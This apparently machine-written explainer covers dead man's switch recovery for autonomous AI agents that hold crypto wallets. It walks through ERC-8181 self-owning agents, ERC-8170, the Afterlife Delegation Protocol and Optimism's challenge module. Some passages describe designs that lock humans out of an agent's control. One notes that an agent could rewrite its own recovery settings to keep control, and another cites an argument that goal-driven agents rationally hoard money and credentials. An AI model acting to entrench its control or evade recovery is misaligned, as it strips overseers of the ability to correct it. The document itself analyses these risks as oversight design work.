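# Dead man's switch recovery for autonomous AI agents: how a human regains control after an agent goes silent

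## What it means for an agent to go silent and for a human to take back control

Dead man's switch recovery lets a named person or group take control of an autonomous AI agent once the agent has stopped proving that it is working. An agent here is an AI system that acts over time with its own credentials, without a person approving each step. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Recovery matters most where the agent holds money or permissions that nobody else can access. Most designs made specifically for agents date from 2025 and 2026, and most of them are drafts or test deployments.

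### The invoice agent

In an invented example, a company sets up an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices from a cryptocurrency wallet holding $50,000. Every hour the agent sends a heartbeat, a signal that it is still running, and the program that governs the wallet records the time of the latest one. The company has named its finance director as the nominee, the person who may take control of the wallet after a timeout of 72 hours without a heartbeat.

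Suppose the last heartbeat arrives at 09:00 on a Monday. At 10:00 none comes, and nothing happens. The agent may have crashed, its server may have lost its connection, or somebody may have forgotten to pay the hosting bill, but the record looks the same in each case. If the agent has stopped, the invoices due on Tuesday and Wednesday go unpaid, but if only the heartbeat has failed, the agent keeps paying them. Any heartbeat before 09:00 on Thursday restarts the 72-hour countdown.

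At 09:00 on Thursday, the finance director gains the right to claim the wallet but does not yet control it. A program of this kind runs only when someone sends it an instruction, so the director has to notice the silence and submit a claim. The program checks that at least 72 hours have passed since the last heartbeat, then completes the takeover by replacing the agent's key with the director's. Even if the agent restarts at noon and works normally, its signature can no longer move money.

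The agent could have failed at any point between 09:00 and 10:00 on Monday. By the time anyone may act, the wallet has been without a working controller for between 71 and 72 hours, and the director's delay adds to that. A shorter timeout would shorten this period, but it would also make a wrongful takeover, one from an agent that was working properly, more likely.

### The train device, and how agent recovery reverses it

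The dead man's switch became common on electric trams and trains, where a single driver replaced a crew of two, leaving nobody else in the cab to stop the vehicle. The Australian Rail Track Corporation's *Standard for Driver Safety Systems* (2005), which covers trains on its New South Wales network, distinguishes two devices. A deadman device needs continuous input. The driver holds a sprung pedal or handle in position, and releasing it applies the emergency brake. A vigilance system needs a separate action within a set time. On a freight train with only a driver aboard, a light comes on after 40 seconds without any input, an alarm sounds at 50 seconds, and the emergency brake applies at 60. The driver cannot release the brake before 90 seconds.

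Ordinary driving actions, such as moving the power controller or sounding the horn, reset the vigilance timer, but holding down the acknowledgement button does not. This rule addresses a weakness of the simple pedal, which an unconscious driver's weight can hold down, as happened in the 2003 Waterfall rail accident. An agent's heartbeat is more like the vigilance button than the pedal because the agent sends a new signal at intervals.

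On the train, the device monitors a human and stops a machine, whereas agent recovery usually monitors the machine and gives control to a human. A train has an obvious safe state, standing still with the brakes on, and the same driver carries on after responding. A wallet with unpaid bills has no such safe state, and a takeover puts a different party in charge, perhaps permanently. A needless emergency stop delays a freight train by some minutes, while a needless takeover takes control of $50,000 away from an agent that was doing its job. This difference is a good reason for the invoice agent's timeout to be 72 hours when the freight driver's is 60 seconds.

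Some proposals for AI keep the original direction, in which the human's silence stops the machine. *Dead-switches as AI safety tools*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a mechanical timer that cuts power to a computing cluster unless a human operator keeps resetting it. The post argues for the idea, but no device was built or tested. One reader objected that such a switch works only while the model stays on hardware fitted with it.

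The same post distinguishes a dead man's switch from a kill switch, which stops a system when someone gives a command. The finance director would be using a kill switch if she saw a payment to an unknown supplier and pressed a button to halt the agent. A kill switch works even when the agent's heartbeats are regular, but someone has to notice the problem and the command has to get through. A dead man's switch triggers when the heartbeats stop, so no one has to detect a fault. For the same reason, it doesn't protect against an agent that pays fraudulent invoices while sending its heartbeats on time.

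### Restarting, freezing and handing over

Once the heartbeats have stopped, an operator can respond in ways that differ in what they do to the agent's authority.

Restarting the process doesn't change the agent's authority. The agent comes back with the same key and resumes paying invoices. This works when the cause of the crash was temporary, and software that supervises other programs does it automatically many times a day. It fails if the cause is permanent, such as a malformed configuration file, because the agent will crash again. It also fails if the key was lost with the server.

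Freezing the wallet suspends the agent's authority to spend from it. The wallet rejects every payment until someone lifts the freeze, so a thief who has silenced the agent and copied its key can't take the money. Suppliers also go unpaid, and if nobody has the power to lift the freeze, the money is effectively lost.

Handing over gives the authority to someone else. The finance director can then pay the overdue invoices, move the balance to a new wallet, or appoint another agent. Dead man's switch recovery means handing over, including any freeze that leads to it, as when the wallet blocks payments after a day of silence and gives the nominee control after three. Handing over is the hardest of these responses to undo. A mistaken restart wastes some computing time and a mistaken freeze costs late fees, but after a mistaken takeover the agent gets its wallet back only if the nominee agrees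 or the rules provide a way.

### Why agents that hold their own keys are different

Most agents in use hardly need dead man's switch recovery. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents into four levels of independence. At Level 1, a human sponsor supplies the accounts, computing and means of payment, so ending the process or revoking the credentials stops the agent. If the invoice agent worked through the company's online banking and went silent, the finance director would log in and pay the bills.

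At Level 2, an agent holds and spends its own funds. It becomes self-funding when its expected revenue E[R] over a period at least equals its operating cost C_op, which covers model calls, tools, hosting, transaction fees and failed attempts. The invoice agent earns nothing, so it is not self-funding, but it does control the money, which is what matters for recovery. At Level 3, an agent also copies itself to new servers, and it persists when copies appear faster than others can take them down. At Level 4, it can also revise its own strategies and code. The scheme is an analytical framework, and Qu and colleagues themselves say that today's systems fall well short of its upper levels and that most depend on a single source of income, typically issuing novelty cryptocurrencies.

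The invoice agent differs from a banking login because it uses a private key, a long secret number that lets a program produce digital signatures anyone can check. On a blockchain, a public record of transactions that many computers keep in agreement, funds can leave an ordinary account only with a signature from that account's key. Qu and colleagues point out that whoever holds the key controls the funds, whereas a bank relies on a verified identity. No one can reset a lost key, even for an owner who can prove the account is theirs.

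An agent with a wallet can pay without asking for approval, but administrators can still shut down the server it runs on. For this reason, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) lists the idea that a wallet puts an agent beyond human control among the field's common misconceptions. Shutting down the server stops the agent but does not recover what it holds. If the invoice agent has the only key, the $50,000 stays in the wallet and nobody can sign for it.

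A smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that can hold funds itself and release them by fixed rules, offers a way round this. The invoice agent's wallet is a smart contract whose rules accept payments signed with the agent's key, record the heartbeats, and let the finance director's key replace the agent's after 72 hours. The company has to include the replacement rule in advance. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper about agents whose principals have died, notes that even the people who wrote a deployed contract cannot recall it. Some contracts let a designated party change the code, which gives that party another way to take control. Without any such provision, nobody can take control after the agent goes silent. *[Draft ERC] Succession-Controlled NFTs*, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, starts from this default, in which a contract's ownership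 does not pass to anyone automatically when its owner dies or permanently loses access, and the assets in it stay locked.

A multisig is an account that acts only when a set number of its key holders sign. Suppose the company had given one key each to the agent and two directors, and required any two signatures. The directors could move the money together at any time, whether or not the agent was silent, so the company would need no timeout. But the agent could not pay a single invoice without a director's signature, which defeats the purpose of having an agent. A multisig is therefore more useful as the nominee, where two of three people must agree before anyone takes over the wallet.

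A trusted execution environment (TEE) is hardware that runs code and holds keys so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter them. Allen and colleagues give it two main properties. Isolation keeps even the operating system from inspecting or tampering with the computation. Remote attestation lets someone on another machine check signed evidence of which program produced a result. Inside a TEE, an agent can generate a key that no person has seen. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes this arrangement, in which even the deployer cannot extract the key or sign in the agent's place.

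*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes Turnkey, a commercial service that keeps an agent's signing key in a TEE and grants or refuses the agent's signature requests under a set policy. A company that controls the policy can limit what the agent signs, which it could not do if the agent had sealed the key itself.

Both arrangements have limits. TEEs defend against hostile software, but Allen and colleagues report that the designs now dominant in servers trade resistance to physical attack for speed. A TEE also can't keep the machine running. If the host cuts the power, the key stays sealed in an inactive processor. A dead man's switch is most clearly useful in this case, because the principal can neither copy the key nor get the agent to sign.

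Agents of this kind exist, though the best-known example, Spore.fun, is an experiment. Launched in 2024, it runs agents that hold their own wallets and social-media accounts, issue tokens to pay for their operation, and create successor agents. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) cites it as a live system in which no human can stop the agents. Qu and colleagues expect that early self-funding agents from commercial developers will more often share a wallet with their developer, or pay surplus into a second wallet that the developer can access, because developers want the income. A developer who can withdraw from a shared wallet has little need for a timeout to recover the money in it.

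### Where the designs part

Designers disagree about when a human should be able to step in if an agent holds its own keys. One view is that control should return only after the agent goes silent, so that nobody can displace it while it keeps proving that it is alive. Cyan and Ruderman's *ERC-8181*, a draft Ethereum standard for agents that own themselves, takes this view. Another is that the nominee should first issue a challenge, a formal demand for proof of life, and wait a set period for an answer. A third is that the human always keeps authority, while the agent's authority expires automatically unless it is renewed.

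A stricter view is that no one should be able to take over, because any route open to a nominee is also open to a thief or to someone who pressures the nominee. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, study agents whose claim to self-sovereignty rests on owning their private keys. *ERC-8170*, another draft Ethereum standard, gives an agent's owner only economic rights and makes the agent responsible for its own recovery. Under that rule, if an invoice agent never came back, the $50,000 would be lost.

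*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes a deployment in which the power to change the programs that govern an agent on a public blockchain ended irreversibly on 2 August 2026. According to the paper, neither the deployer nor the operator of the host machine can now alter those programs, but an operator who holds the agent's key can still act as the agent.

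## Control that returns only after silence: the self-owning agent

The draft *ERC-8181* proposes a common format for agents that no person owns. It lets a nominee step in only after the agent goes silent. Kieran Cyan and Michael Alan Ruderman wrote it at Cyan Society, an American nonprofit that campaigns for AI personhood. The AI agent in their test deployment is also named Kieran, so the first author appears to be an AI.

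Ruderman submitted the draft to Ethereum's collection of application standards on 2 March 2026, as pull request 1579. In late March it was still waiting for an editor's review. Its authors' summary covers recovery in a couple of lines. *The Agent That Owns Itself* (Antoine, 2026), an article for a company that makes blockchain-monitoring software, sets out the functions and permissions in more detail. A month later, *What Does It Mean to Sell an AI Agent?* (Antoine, 2026) listed ERC-8181 among three "live standards", but the only deployment it describes is on a test network.

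### An account that holds its own token

A non-fungible token (NFT) is a unique entry on a blockchain with one holder at a time. *ERC-6551*, a 2023 Ethereum proposal, gives every NFT its own smart-contract account, usually called a token-bound account. A shared registry computes the account's address from the NFT, so the two stay paired permanently. Whoever holds the NFT controls the account.

Suppose the company creates an NFT for its invoice agent and puts the $50,000 in the matching account. The company controls the money as long as it holds the NFT, and it can hand everything to a buyer by transferring the NFT. A thief who got the NFT could do the same.

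ERC-8181 removes the outside holder by moving the NFT into the account that the NFT controls. Moving it out requires control of the account, which requires holding the NFT, so an outsider cannot gain control. Cyan and Ruderman call this the Ouroboros loop, after the mythical snake that swallows its own tail.

Other people who work with these accounts treat such a loop as an accident. Spark's *Tokenbound Account*, a vendor's glossary entry, ranks it as the most critical risk of these accounts, because the token and everything in the account become permanently inaccessible. In the forum discussion of *ERC-6551*, one participant suggested that whenever an account receives an NFT, it should check the chain of owners for its own address. This would catch many accidental loops, though not all, and might also block the loop that ERC-8181 requires.

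A self-owning agent stays usable because ERC-8181 adds a separate list of executors, the keys or programs permitted to act for the agent's account. An executor calls the ERC-8181 contract's `executeOnBehalf` function with an instruction, and the contract checks the executor's permissions before carrying out the instruction.

The company therefore has to register the agent's key as an executor while it still holds the NFT. If it closes the loop first, the account owns an NFT that nobody can operate, and nobody can add an executor. Antoine warns that this mistake is permanent, but doesn't say whether a nominee appointed beforehand could undo it. Since anyone can send money to an account's address, a careful company would close the loop with a few dollars inside, have the agent make a trial payment, and only then deposit the $50,000.

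Closing the loop also rules out an ordinary sale. An attempt to transfer the NFT fails, as Antoine explains, and control can pass only through a change of executors. The account keeps its address when the executors change, along with any reputation or work history that other systems attach to that address. If a nominee took over this way, outsiders might not notice that a person now controlled the account.

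### Six permissions in one number

ERC-8181 stores each executor's permissions as a single six-bit number. Bit *i* adds 2^i to that number when it is on.

| Bit | Permission | Value | What the executor may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | EXECUTE_CALL | 1 | Call another contract |
| 1 | EXECUTE_DELEGATECALL | 2 | Run another contract's code as if it were the account's own |
| 2 | ANCHOR | 4 | Record a fingerprint of the agent's memory or work |
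| 3 | MANAGE_EXECUTORS | 8 | Add, remove or change executors |
| 4 | TRANSFER_ASSETS | 16 | Move money or tokens out of the account |
| 5 | SUBMIT_LIVENESS | 32 | Send liveness proofs |

A monitoring program that only sends heartbeats needs bit 5, so its number is 2^5 = 32. A trading agent that calls other contracts and moves assets needs bits 0 and 4, which gives 2^0 + 2^4 = 17. The invoice agent has to call contracts, pay suppliers and send heartbeats, so its number is 1 + 16 + 32 = 49.

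The contract checks the relevant bit for each request. In binary, 49 is 110001. The bit for managing executors is 001000, and that position in 49 is zero, so the agent can pay suppliers but can't appoint another executor.

Adding that permission would raise the agent's number to 57. The agent could then replace its key if it leaked, but a thief with the key could also remove the agent and install his own executor. Unless the contract stops managers from granting permissions they lack, even an executor whose number is 8 could give itself all six permissions, for a total of 63.

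The permissions may not separate these powers as well as their names suggest. On Ethereum, a payment in a token such as a dollar-backed stablecoin is a call to that token's contract, so whether TRANSFER_ASSETS adds a real restriction depends on how the ERC-8181 contract distinguishes payments from other calls. EXECUTE_DELEGATECALL is even more dangerous because it runs another contract's code with the account's own authority, and an agent that only pays invoices doesn't need it.

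Because sending heartbeats is a separate permission, the company could also give it to a monitoring program. The heartbeats would then show only that the monitor was running, whatever had happened to the agent.

Antoine recommends reading the public record of executor changes before believing a claim that an agent owns itself. If a person's ordinary account ever had permission to manage executors, he considers the claim "conditional at best". By this test, the invoice agent would not own itself if the finance director kept that permission, because she could displace the agent without waiting for a timeout.

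### How recovery runs

Before closing the loop, the company calls `setRecoveryConfig` with the NFT's number, the finance director's address and a timeout in seconds, which is 259,200 for 72 hours. The function accepts one address as nominee, but that address can belong to a multisig, so the company could name a group instead of the director.

The agent calls `submitLivenessProof` every hour. The function takes the NFT's number and an attestation, which is evidence that the agent is running. The contract publishes both with the time. The last proof arrives at 09:00 on Monday.

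Recovery becomes possible once the time since the last proof passes the timeout:

t_now − t_last > 259,200 seconds

The invoice agent reaches that point just after 09:00 on Thursday. If it comes back at 10:00, before the director has acted, a new proof would presumably restart the countdown, because the contract measures from the latest proof.

The director takes over by calling `triggerRecovery`, whose only input is the NFT's number. The contract then publishes her address and the time of the recovery. She doesn't have to give a reason or show that the agent has failed. Antoine lists no function that would let the agent object after her call, as it could in a design with a challenge.

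### What the functions leave open

Antoine describes the attestation as a TEE quote (the signed evidence used in remote attestation), a signature or "anything the recovery logic considers valid". If the contract checks a TEE quote, each heartbeat shows that a particular program is still running. If it accepts any data from a key with the right permission, a heartbeat shows only that something has access to the key, so a simple script could keep sending heartbeats long after the agent's model had stopped responding.

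Antoine says that the company sets the nominee before the loop closes, but not who can change the nominee or the timeout later. None of the six permissions mentions recovery settings. If the contract lets the NFT's holder change them, which would be a natural rule for a token contract, the agent's own account could do so once the loop closes, because it is then the holder. An executor with EXECUTE_CALL might be able to make that account call `setRecoveryConfig`. The invoice agent could then replace the finance director with another address, or extend the timeout from 72 hours to 100 years. A switch that the agent can change still helps when a server fails, but not against an agent that acts to keep its control or a thief who has copied its key.

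But if nobody can change the settings, the company can't name a successor when the director leaves or loses her key, and it may find this out only after the agent has gone silent. The company could avoid this problem by naming as the nominee a multisig whose members can replace one another, because the nominee's address would stay the same when the people behind it changed.

It is also unclear what powers the director gains, because the record of a recovery contains her address and the time but doesn't list them. The contract might make her an executor with all six permissions. She could then pay the overdue invoices, but the agent's old key would keep working until somebody removed it, and an agent that restarted on Friday might pay the same suppliers again. The contract might instead move the NFT to her, which would open the loop and return the account to ordinary human ownership. Or it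 might only let her appoint a new executor.

These outcomes would affect the $50,000 very differently, and the function's name could describe any of them. A company that wanted to rely on `triggerRecovery` would have to read the contract's code or test it.

### The test deployment

Cyan and Ruderman put a reference implementation on Base Sepolia, a test network whose coins have no market value. Cyan Society lists liveness and recovery among the features of the standard and its implementation. According to Antoine, the agent called itself through its own account on 28 December 2025.

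The paper reports that Kieran, an agent running on the Letta framework, recorded a fingerprint of its own memory on the network. According to the paper, Kieran decided when to do this, computed the fingerprint and requested the signature without human involvement. The signing key belonged to Lit Protocol, a service that keeps keys on behalf of programs. The paper says that Lit held the key in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of hardware, whereas Antoine says that Lit spreads keys across its network and needs no special hardware.

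This is reasonable evidence that an agent can act through a closed loop, but it doesn't test recovery. Antoine reports that the executor on the test network has only the ANCHOR permission (number 4). It can't send a liveness proof or move money. Neither he nor the paper reports that a nominee has ever taken over an agent, even in a rehearsal.

Testing the recovery would take little effort. The developers could set a timeout of one hour, stop the agent, call `triggerRecovery`, and record what the nominee and the old executor could each do afterwards. They could also try to change the nominee from the agent's side. Until somebody publishes such a test, the only support for ERC-8181's recovery mechanism is its specification.

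### The case for keeping the owner out

Cyan and Ruderman lock out the owner more for the sake of identity and authorship than for money. They want an agent to be able to sign a scientific paper as its author and answer for the paper later. To support this, the agent records a hash of its memory on the blockchain. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data changes. When the agent finishes a piece of work, it also records a hash of the work, linked to its memory at that time. A reader can then check that a given paper came from an agent with a given memory on a given date.

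This record is less reliable if the owner can take over at any moment. The owner could sign a paper in the agent's name, or edit the agent's memory and record the edited version as the original. The blockchain would accept either, because the signature would be valid. Readers would have to trust the owner, which the record was supposed to make unnecessary. They also couldn't be sure who was responsible for a harmful message, since the owner could sign it and blame the agent.

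Recovery after silence balances this concern against the risk of losing the agent altogether. While the agent is working, nobody else can sign for it. If a nominee takes over, the public record shows when, so readers can still trust earlier signatures and know that later ones may be someone else's.

Cyan Society's motto is "AI Personhood is Alignment", and it presents its standard as infrastructure for possible persons. The argument about records assumes only that a record is less trustworthy when somebody could have forged it, and doesn't depend on AIs being persons.

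It does depend on conditions outside the blockchain. If an employee can copy the executor's key from the agent's server, the employee can sign as the agent no matter who owns the NFT. The draft recommends a TEE for this reason but doesn't require one, and it labels deployments without a TEE as "trust-dependent". A protected key doesn't guarantee an independent agent either. The draft lists a "brainwashing problem" among the risks, presumably meaning that someone could rewrite the agent's memory or control what it reads, and the agent would then sign the results itself.

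Invoice payments are a poor fit for this argument. The proposal excludes payments and is meant for cases where it matters more that the agent is the same one than that it can pay. A supplier cares that the right amount arrives, not which agent sent it or what the agent remembered at the time. The company has a claim to the $50,000 whether or not the agent is silent. Closing the loop would give the company a guarantee of authorship that nobody had requested, but the company could no longer stop a wrong payment.

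### Caretaker or controller

Cyan and Ruderman describe recovery as a way to keep an agent going when its infrastructure fails. Antoine describes the same function as a way for a human to regain control of an agent that has gone silent or behaved unexpectedly. This difference determines what the finance director should do on Thursday morning.

If the purpose is continuity, she is a caretaker. She finds out why the agent stopped, rents a new server, restores the agent's memory from a backup, and checks it against the last hash on the blockchain. She then registers a new key for the agent, removes the old one, and gives up whatever powers the recovery gave her. The $50,000 remains the agent's to spend, and she uses it only to pay for the repair.

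Even a small failure may make this kind of recovery necessary. Antoine notes that AWS Nitro Enclaves, one of the TEEs compatible with the design, has no persistent storage. If the agent's key existed only inside such an enclave, a restart would destroy it, and the agent would need a new key to resume work.

A caretaker also needs a backup of the agent's memory, because the hash on the blockchain can confirm that a backup is genuine but can't be used to reconstruct a lost memory. If the agent last recorded its memory a week before the failure, the director can check the backup only up to that date. This is awkward for a proposal that defines an agent's identity by its accumulated experience, because the restored agent would be missing some of that experience.

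If the purpose is control, the director acts for the company. She revokes the agent's key, moves the money somewhere safe, pays the overdue invoices herself and investigates what happened. She has no duty to restart the agent. If she finds that the agent was working and only its heartbeats had failed, she could still keep the account, whereas a caretaker would have to hand it back.

By Antoine's description, the nominee can call `triggerRecovery` only after the agent's liveness proofs have stopped, so she could not use it against a rogue agent that kept sending them. He therefore claims too much when he offers the function as the answer to his article's opening example, an agent that has gone rogue and is rapidly using up its tokens.

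The paper's interpretation fits the rest of the design better, since the loop was built to keep outside controllers away. But a statement of purpose doesn't limit what a nominee can do. Even if the contract gave the director only the power to appoint an executor, the least a caretaker would need, she could appoint herself and withdraw the $50,000. Unless the contract contains further limits, her duties exist only in whatever agreement she has with the company, so the choice of nominee matters. A written agreement should say whether she must try to restart the agent, how much she may spend trying, and when she must hand back control.

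### Agents that nobody may take over

*ERC-8170*, which Idon Liu of Pentagon Games proposed in February 2026, has no nominee. It leaves recovery to the agent, which holds its own private key and encrypts its own memory. A human can own the agent's NFT, but transferring or cloning the agent requires both the agent's and the owner's signatures. According to the draft, nobody should move an agent without its participation, because it has to save and organise its data before the move to work properly afterwards.

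These rules leave the owner of a silent agent with few options. An agent that can't sign can't approve a transfer or a clone. The owner can still derive a key to the agent's memory, and could perhaps start a new agent with the same memories. But the new agent couldn't sign for the old one's account unless the old agent had saved its private key in that memory. In that case, the owner could have taken the money at any time.

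The draft is also unclear about which account holds an agent's money. It requires the agent to have an ordinary account with its own private key, but elsewhere describes the agent as a token-bound account that controls its own assets. If the $50,000 were in the ordinary account, it would be lost with the key. Under ERC-6551, whoever holds an NFT controls its token-bound account, and here the human owner holds the NFT. The owner might therefore be able to take money from that account even while the agent was working, unless the ERC-8170 contract changes that rule.

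*Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, by Botao Amber Hu and Iris Long, is a speculative design project that explores a more extreme version. A person writes a will containing instructions, and after the person dies, an agent carries them out indefinitely, using money the person left to it. Hu and Long built a website where people draft these wills and rehearse them in a simulation, but Hu and Long have never activated one.

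They argue for excluding human control because every traditional way of acting after death depends on someone who may not cooperate. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts, but Brod kept them, and *The Trial* survived. A relative, a trustee or a court can likewise depart from a will. An agent that none of them can redirect would do what the dead person asked.

The protocol's dead man's switch monitors the human rather than the agent. The longer a person is silent, the more their silence counts as evidence of death, but any authenticated sign of life from them overrides all other evidence. The money passes to the agent only after the protocol has accepted the death.

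If the agent itself later goes silent because its operator has disappeared, it becomes dormant. Anyone can then revive it by proving that they have its memories and presenting a fresh attestation of the program they are running. This open offer replaces the nominee, and whoever revives the agent collects a bounty that grows with time but gains no authority over the agent's money.

If the invoice agent worked this way, with a bounty that started at $100 and rose by $100 a day, someone with a copy of its memory would restart it once the bounty covered the cost and trouble. The rest of the $50,000 would stay under the agent's control. This would work well if the agent had stopped because of an unpaid hosting bill, but it would fail if no copy of the memory survived. If an error in the memory had caused the crash, the revived agent would probably crash again, and the company would have paid a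 stranger without getting a working agent back.

The protocol also lets the agent spend only the investment return on its money, so that the money never runs out. This safeguard suits a memorial better than a business. At an assumed return of 4% a year, $50,000 would produce $2,000, which might pay for an online archive but would not cover many suppliers' invoices.

Hu and Long's design leaves people only the control that the dead person agreed to in advance. A will can allow a group of descendants, a court or a community vote to terminate the agent. The core functions in the specification include one for ending the agent, but none that lets a person take control of the agent and its money.

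The main objection to such agents is that nobody can put things right when they do harm. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026), which shares an author with the afterlife protocol, calls this an accountability gap. Responsibility spreads across the agent's designers, its infrastructure providers, the people who govern the protocol and those who do business with the agent. Familiar safeguards, such as human approval of decisions or removal by a platform, no longer work. If an invoice agent under such rules began paying a fraudster, each party could blame another, and none could take control of the account to stop the payments.

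Hu and Long raise a version of the objection against their own design. The law has long restricted dead people's power to control property, because circumstances change and the dead can't reconsider. A living trustee can disobey an instruction that has begun to hurt people. Kafka asked Max Brod to burn his manuscripts, and Brod refused, but a faithful agent would have burned them. Hu and Long's provision for termination partly answers the objection, but it works only if the dead person foresaw the need for it.

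Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, a commentary, argues that an agent needn't be conscious to become self-sovereign. An agent with a long-term goal may find it rational to keep its money, computing power and credentials because losing them would get in the way of the goal. This argument about incentives doesn't show that any particular agent behaves this way. If it is right, though, a rule against takeover would protect some of the agents that people have most reason to stop.

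The defenders argue that a thief could use the same access that a nominee is given. This argument has some merit for a will, where relatives may want the money for themselves, and for an agent whose signature has to be beyond suspicion. It is much weaker for the invoice agent, whose company would be accepting the permanent loss of $50,000 to guard against its own finance director.

The accountability objection also applies to ERC-8181 while the agent keeps sending heartbeats, because the agent's nominee has no power until the heartbeats stop.

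## Asking before taking control: challenges, guardians and cancellation windows

Under ERC-8181, once the timeout has passed, the finance director can claim the wallet without the agent getting a chance to object. In other designs, silence only triggers a challenge, and control transfers only if no answer comes in time.

A missed heartbeat leaves open whether the agent has failed, and a challenge lets a working agent show that it hasn't with one short transaction. Asking first delays the company's recovery of the wallet when the agent has failed, but it can prevent a wrongful takeover when only the heartbeats have stopped. An unanswered challenge is also stronger evidence of failure than a run of missed heartbeats. Heartbeats can stop without anyone noticing, but a challenge explicitly warns the agent, and any engineers who receive alerts, that the wallet is about to change hands.

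### Why Optimism stopped tracking each signer

Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum, has tried both approaches on multisigs. It designed the first version, specified in *Safe Contract Extensions*, for its Security Council. The software recorded when each key holder last signed a transaction. A holder with nothing to sign could call a function named `showLiveness` instead. If a holder stayed silent for too long, anyone could have that holder removed.

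After each removal, the software reset the number of required signatures to the smallest number that was at least 75% of the remaining holders. An eight-member council would need six signatures. After losing one member, it would still need six, so it could act only if no more than one of the remaining seven was unavailable. If the membership fell below a set minimum, the software removed all remaining members and gave the account to a party chosen in advance.

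The members had to keep renewing their proofs of life. Meeting notes from the OP Security Council record that one completed check brought everyone "back up to 90+ days". Optimism's engineering article *Liveness Module* (2026) says that signers found the renewals inconvenient, and that many multisigs include people who rarely sign but are useful as backups. Malicious signers were a more serious problem, because they could sign every proof of life but refuse to sign anything else, leaving the multisig unable to act.

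### How the challenge works

The replacement asks whether the multisig as a whole can still act. It works with accounts made using Safe, a widely used multisig program.

1. The key holders install the module, choose a fallback owner (the nominee) and set a response period.
2. The fallback owner calls `challenge`. The module checks who is calling and whether a challenge is already open, then records the time.
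3. To answer, enough key holders sign a transaction that makes the multisig call `respond`. This cancels the challenge.
4. If the response period ends without an answer, the fallback owner can claim the account. The module removes the old key holders and makes the fallback owner the only one.

Optimism expects the fallback owner to act as a caretaker and use this control to appoint a working set of key holders. It suggests choosing another multisig with stronger security for this role. The strongest multisig has no stronger one to fall back on, so Optimism proposes that two well-defended and independent multisigs could act as fallbacks for each other.

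The module also removes any guard, an add-on that checks each transaction, because a faulty guard may be the reason the multisig stopped working. Optimism's official specification, *Safer Safes*, warns that if the guard was delaying payments, removing it may let old transactions with valid signatures go through, even ones the holders had cancelled. The fallback owner should invalidate these old transactions during the recovery.

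Only the fallback owner can issue a challenge, because otherwise anyone could keep the key holders busy with repeated challenges. A flaw in the Argent wallet made a similar attack possible. Argent normally required half of a wallet's guardians, the people or devices its owner had chosen to help with recovery, to sign a recovery request. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2020) discovered that a wallet without guardians required no signatures, so anyone could start a recovery on it. The firm counted 329 wallets at immediate risk. A wallet stayed locked while a recovery was pending, and although its owner had 36 hours to cancel, the attacker could immediately start another. Argent fixed the flaw a week after the firm reported it.

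Optimism's `challenge` function only records a start time, so the multisig can keep making payments. If the fallback owner turns hostile, the key holders can answer the challenge and choose someone else.

The multisig can also answer late, because the `respond` function doesn't check whether the response period has ended. According to a comment in the code, this gives the multisig more flexibility. It makes sense because an answer requires the same number of signatures as any other transaction, so even a late one shows that the multisig can still act and doesn't need recovery. If a multisig with a seven-day response period answers on the ninth day, it keeps its account unless the fallback owner has already claimed it.

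A challenge protects a working multisig only if the multisig can answer it. *Optimism SaferSafes Security Review* (MiloTruck, R0bert and Goiriz, 2025), a draft audit, found two ways a multisig might be unable to. The first involved multisigs that delay all their transactions. Optimism requires the response period to be at least twice the delay, but key holders could bypass this check by lengthening the delay while it was switched off. With a three-day response period and a five-day delay, an answer signed immediately would take effect two days too late. Optimism fixed this in the code.

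The second problem arose if the key holders disabled the module during a challenge. Nobody could answer the challenge while the module was off, but the response period continued, so the fallback owner might be able to claim the account as soon as the key holders turned the module back on. Optimism's operating instructions therefore tell key holders to clear the module's settings when they disable it.

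Optimism marks the specification as "Production", and L2BEAT, a site that monitors such networks, lists the contract on Ethereum. The module has published code, an audit and a live deployment, so it is better supported than ERC-8181's recovery function. But none of these sources describes a real takeover.

### Four of seven and three of seven

Suppose seven people hold keys to a multisig and any four can act. If four of them lose their keys, the other three can't make a payment or answer a challenge, so the fallback owner takes over. In general, a multisig with N key holders and a quorum of q stops working when N − q + 1 holders are missing, which here is 7 − 4 + 1 = 4.

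Now suppose that nobody has lost a key but three of the seven holders are malicious. They need one more signature to answer the challenge. If the four honest holders refuse to sign, the challenge succeeds and the fallback owner can replace the malicious three. This is how Optimism deals with signers who will sign only proofs of life.

The honest holders don't need to refuse to answer in this case, because the four of them can already remove the others. Refusing becomes useful if one honest holder has also lost a key. Then neither the three remaining honest holders nor the three malicious ones can act alone, and the honest holders can bring in the fallback owner by not answering. All three have to understand this, since one who signed the answer out of habit would give the malicious group its fourth signature. Refusing also helps in a five-of-seven multisig, where three malicious holders can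 block every transaction but need two honest signatures to answer.

The protection fails in a three-of-seven multisig if three holders are malicious, because they can answer every challenge themselves, whatever the four honest holders do. The failed challenge would be a smaller problem than the other things those three could do, such as appointing a fallback owner who is on their side or taking the money.

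The same is true when the quorum is exactly half. *Security Council*, a forum post about the body that protects the naming service ENS, describes an eight-member multisig that acts on four signatures. If that multisig used Optimism's module, four malicious members could answer a challenge while the other four refused. Only a quorum above half guarantees that malicious members need a majority to answer alone.

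### Guardians and the right to object

Wallets for individual users often rely on guardians for recovery. IPTF, which publishes design patterns on Ethereum's website, describes the usual procedure. The owner registers N guardians and sets the number, M, who must approve a recovery. If the owner loses the key, M guardians sign a proposal that names a new one, which starts a cancellation window. The current owner can cancel the change during this window. Otherwise, anyone can complete it afterwards, and the old key stops working. In IPTF's example, the owner loses a phone, three of five guardians propose a new key, and the owner regains the wallet after 48 hours.

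The guardians can propose a new key without first waiting for a period of silence. The owner's failure to object during the cancellation window replaces that wait, so the procedure works like a challenge with the successor named in advance.

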